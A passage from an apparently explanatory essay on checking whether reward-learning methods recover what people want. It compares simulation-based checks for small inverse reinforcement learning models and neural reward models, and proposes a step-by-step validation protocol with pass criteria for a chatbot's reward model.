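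Kim and colleagues then simulated players from the fitted models and refitted the part that chooses the planning depth. In the road-crossing game, the rank correlation between true and recovered values was 0.90 for how much a person's planning depth shifts with danger, but only 0.59 for how much it varies overall. They also simulated players whose planning did not depend on the situation. The true variability was zero, but the refitted estimates were about half as large as those for the first set of simulated players. These estimates still correlated with the real participants' anxiety scores at −0.24, compared with −0.30 in the real data. The paper's main link between planning and anxiety could therefore arise even if nobody's planning varied with the situation.

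That second simulation was more useful, and it resembles the test that exposed the spurious confirmation bias in the slot-machine experiments. But the reward stayed fixed throughout, so the study tested whether the method recovers planning but not whether it recovers what people want.

### Verdicts on each check

A check can be routine for a small IRL model but impractical for a neural reward model. The small model has few reward weights and takes seconds or minutes to fit, while the neural model may take hours on expensive hardware.

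| Check | Small IRL model | Neural reward model | Failure it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of a planted reward | Adopt | Adopt | Too little data, ambiguous rewards, faulty fitting | Extra models, and training runs to test behaviour |
| Recovery under a wrong choice model | Adopt | Adopt | Habits that end up in the reward | A new set of models for each habit |
| Confusion matrix over choice models | Adopt | Adapt | Choice models the data cannot separate | Hundreds of fits |
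| Agreement across retraining | Adapt | Adopt | Scores the data leave undetermined | A few more reward models |
| Repeated annotation | Adapt | Adopt | Noise mistaken for differences in taste | A few thousand more choices |
| Transfer to new settings | Adopt | Adapt | Rewards that hold only where the model learned them | New environments or comparisons |
| Simulating the fitted annotator | Adopt | Adapt | Choice patterns the model cannot produce | Very little |
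| Recovery of individual weights | Adopt | Leave | Trade-offs between weights | Very little |

**Planted rewards.** With a small IRL model, researchers can plant hundreds of different rewards and measure the STARC distance between each one and the reward the model recovers. With a neural reward model they can test only a few, so the choice of gold model matters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the learner, to mimic human preferences that are too complex for the learner to capture. But if both models come from the same family and share blind spots, recovery will look easier than it is, even with a larger gold model. Adding a second gold model from another developer is a simple precaution.

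Reward learning most needs to adopt **checks with a wrong choice model**, which are missing from the main results of Gao's, Aouad's and Raychev's experiments. Their artificial annotators either always follow the gold reward or depart from it as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Researchers can give an annotator a habit by changing some labels in an existing data set, for example by adding 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer. Most of the extra work is training another reward model. For IRL, researchers can simulate people who undervalue the future, misjudge where their actions lead, or consider fewer options than the observer assumes. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which that last mismatch was sometimes catastrophic.

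The theory cannot replace this check, because a researcher cannot use it to determine whether her situation is closer to Skalse and Abate's worst cases or to Hong and colleagues' reassuring result. She can find out by running a simulation with the planned data and a plausible habit.

**Confusion matrices** suit small IRL models, provided researchers simulate enough data sets. If researchers recover the right model 80% of the time, they can estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points with 150 data sets, and to within about 12 with 40.

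A neural reward model can absorb annotators' habit of choosing answers by length, so the confusion matrix will show a plain Bradley-Terry model being mistaken for one that represents the habit separately. This is useful to know before paying annotators, because more comparisons of the same kind will not distinguish the two models. The developer should instead ask for something else, such as ratings against a fixed standard. She can reduce the computation this check needs by freezing the network and refitting only its last layer.

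**Retraining.** Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave the same answer noticeably different scores. This comparison overstates the problem because it includes harmless differences in the models' overall score levels. Researchers should instead compare the score gaps between answers across models.

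Real disagreement does matter for training, though. In an example with three possible answers, Banerjee and colleagues drew noisy scores many times and optimised against them. The result was worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, but only 0.15% of the time when the optimisation gave less weight to uncertain scores. They also trained language models 80 times with each method, and giving less weight to uncertain scores produced more consistent results. One of these experiments used a separate reward model as the truth.

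Checking whether models agree cannot reveal an error they all share. In Kim and colleagues' study, the rewards learned in different runs correlated at about 0.77 to 0.87 on average. On the highway task, rewards from their method and the standard one agreed about as well as rewards from separate runs of the same method. Either the learned reward is insensitive to assumptions about planning, or both methods make the same mistake. For small IRL models, researchers usually need to check agreement by refitting from many starting points and on separate halves of the data instead.

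**Repeated annotation.** Suppose 73% of annotators pick answer A over answer B. They may all be unsure, each with a 73% chance of picking A, in which case an annotator asked twice will give the same answer 61% of the time. Or 73% may firmly prefer A and the rest B, in which case she will always give the same answer. Two different annotators agree 61% of the time in both cases, so asking the same person again is the only way to tell the cases apart from picks alone. The gap between sessions should be long enough for her to forget her first answer. In IRL, the equivalent is to watch the same person in the same environment twice.

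**Transfer.** An IRL researcher can learn a reward in one grid and test it in another where actions lead to different places. This exposes rewards like the shaped one in the gym example. For a chatbot, the most important new setting is the set of answers it gives after optimisation. Developers should also leave one kind of prompt, such as medical questions, out of the reward model's training data and measure how much worse the model does on those prompts.

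**Simulating the fitted annotator.** The developer simulates picks using the reward model and the assumed choice rule, then checks whether they look like the real ones. One useful pattern to compare is the cycle, where annotators pick A over B, B over C and C over A. If three answers are equally good and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a quarter of such triples will form a cycle. Far fewer cycles in the real picks than in the simulated ones would suggest that annotators are more consistent than the formula implies. This check takes little extra work, but it cannot detect a habit of picking longer answers if the reward model has learned it, because the simulated picks will show the same habit.

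### A protocol for a chatbot's reward model

The following protocol is a proposal for a developer who plans to collect 100,000 human comparisons. Its thresholds are judgements, and she should adjust them to her purpose before she sees any results.

1. **Measure the annotators' habits.** Give 40 annotators a written scoring rule, and have each judge 100 pairs of answers whose correct scores are known. Estimate how much length, order and agreement with the user affect their picks beyond the scores. With 4,000 picks, a habit that adds about 0.1 to the log-odds should be detectable, or somewhat more if annotators differ a lot.
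2. **Plant three rewards.** Use two large reward models from different developers and one hand-written rule, such as a point for each correct fact and minus a point for each false one.
3. **Simulate four annotators for each reward.** Use the pairs of answers planned for the real study. One annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one also favours longer answers, one favours answers that agree with the user, and one picks at random 10% of the time. Set the two habits at twice the strength measured in step 1, since people may behave differently without a scoring rule.
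4. **Test whether the data can separate the choice models.** Simulate 100 smaller data sets of 10,000 comparisons from each of the four annotators, and fit all four choice models to each data set, retraining only the last layer of the network.
5. **Train three reward models on each full data set**, with different random seeds. This makes 36 models. If that is too expensive, use a smaller network and repeat the worst cases at full size.
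6. **Optimise by best-of-n.** Generate 1,024 answers to each of 500 new prompts, once. For every reward model, find the answer it scores highest among the first 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, and record that answer's planted reward.
7. **Train six chatbots by reinforcement learning.** For each planted reward, use one reward model from the Bradley-Terry annotator and one from the annotator with the length habit.
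8. **Collect the real comparisons.** Include 1,000 pairs that the same annotator sees again two weeks later, 1,000 that a second annotator also judges, and 500 sets of three answers in which annotators compare every pair. Train five reward models.
9. **Check the finished chatbot.** Collect 1,000 new human comparisons of answers it gives after training.

Step 6 can replace most of the reinforcement learning because Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between learned and true reward under both methods. The main measure is the recovered share:

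recovered share = gain from choosing by the learned reward / gain from choosing by the planted reward

If both rewards are normally distributed within each prompt, this share equals the correlation between them. For a share of 0.7, 500 prompts should be enough to estimate it to within about 0.03.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry annotator | Recovered share of at least 0.7 at n = 256 for every planted reward, and no fall in true reward from n = 256 to n = 1,024 |
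| Annotators with a habit or lapses | Recovered share at most 0.1 lower than with the Bradley-Terry annotator |
| Absorbed habits | Among answers with equal planted reward, long and short ones differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations in learned score, and so do agreeing and disagreeing ones |
| Choice models | The right one wins on at least 80 of its 100 data sets |
| Reinforcement learning | The final chatbot keeps at least 90% of its highest gain in planted reward |
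| Retraining on real data | Any two of the five models prefer the same answer in at least 90% of pairs, before and after chatbot training |
| Simulated picks | The real shares of cycles and repeated picks fall within the 95% range of the simulations |
| New answers | Accuracy on the new human comparisons is at most 5 percentage points below accuracy on the old ones |

The 5-point limit in the last row is about the smallest drop that 1,000 old and 1,000 new comparisons can reliably distinguish from chance.

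A standard Bradley-Terry model will probably fail the tests that include a length habit, because it doesn't separate length from quality. The developer then has to change the method or the questions she asks annotators, and she can rerun the simulations before paying for 100,000 comparisons. If the true reward peaks at n = 64, she can keep the method and limit how far she optimises. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the only failure is in retraining, it may be enough to average several reward models or give less weight to scores that differ between them.

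For a small IRL model, the same protocol needs more simulations and less hardware. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of how travellers learn from experience, reported the bias, error and correlation for each parameter across 100 simulated data sets, a reasonable minimum. The researcher should plant 100 rewards for each choice model and require a STARC distance below 0.1 in at least 90 of them, both in the environment where she learned the reward and in one where actions lead to different places. For the confusion matrix, Wise and colleagues' 150 data sets per model are a good standard. If the reward passes in the first environment and fails in the second, she can still use it to predict what people will do in the first, but she should not give it to an AI system that will act in the second.
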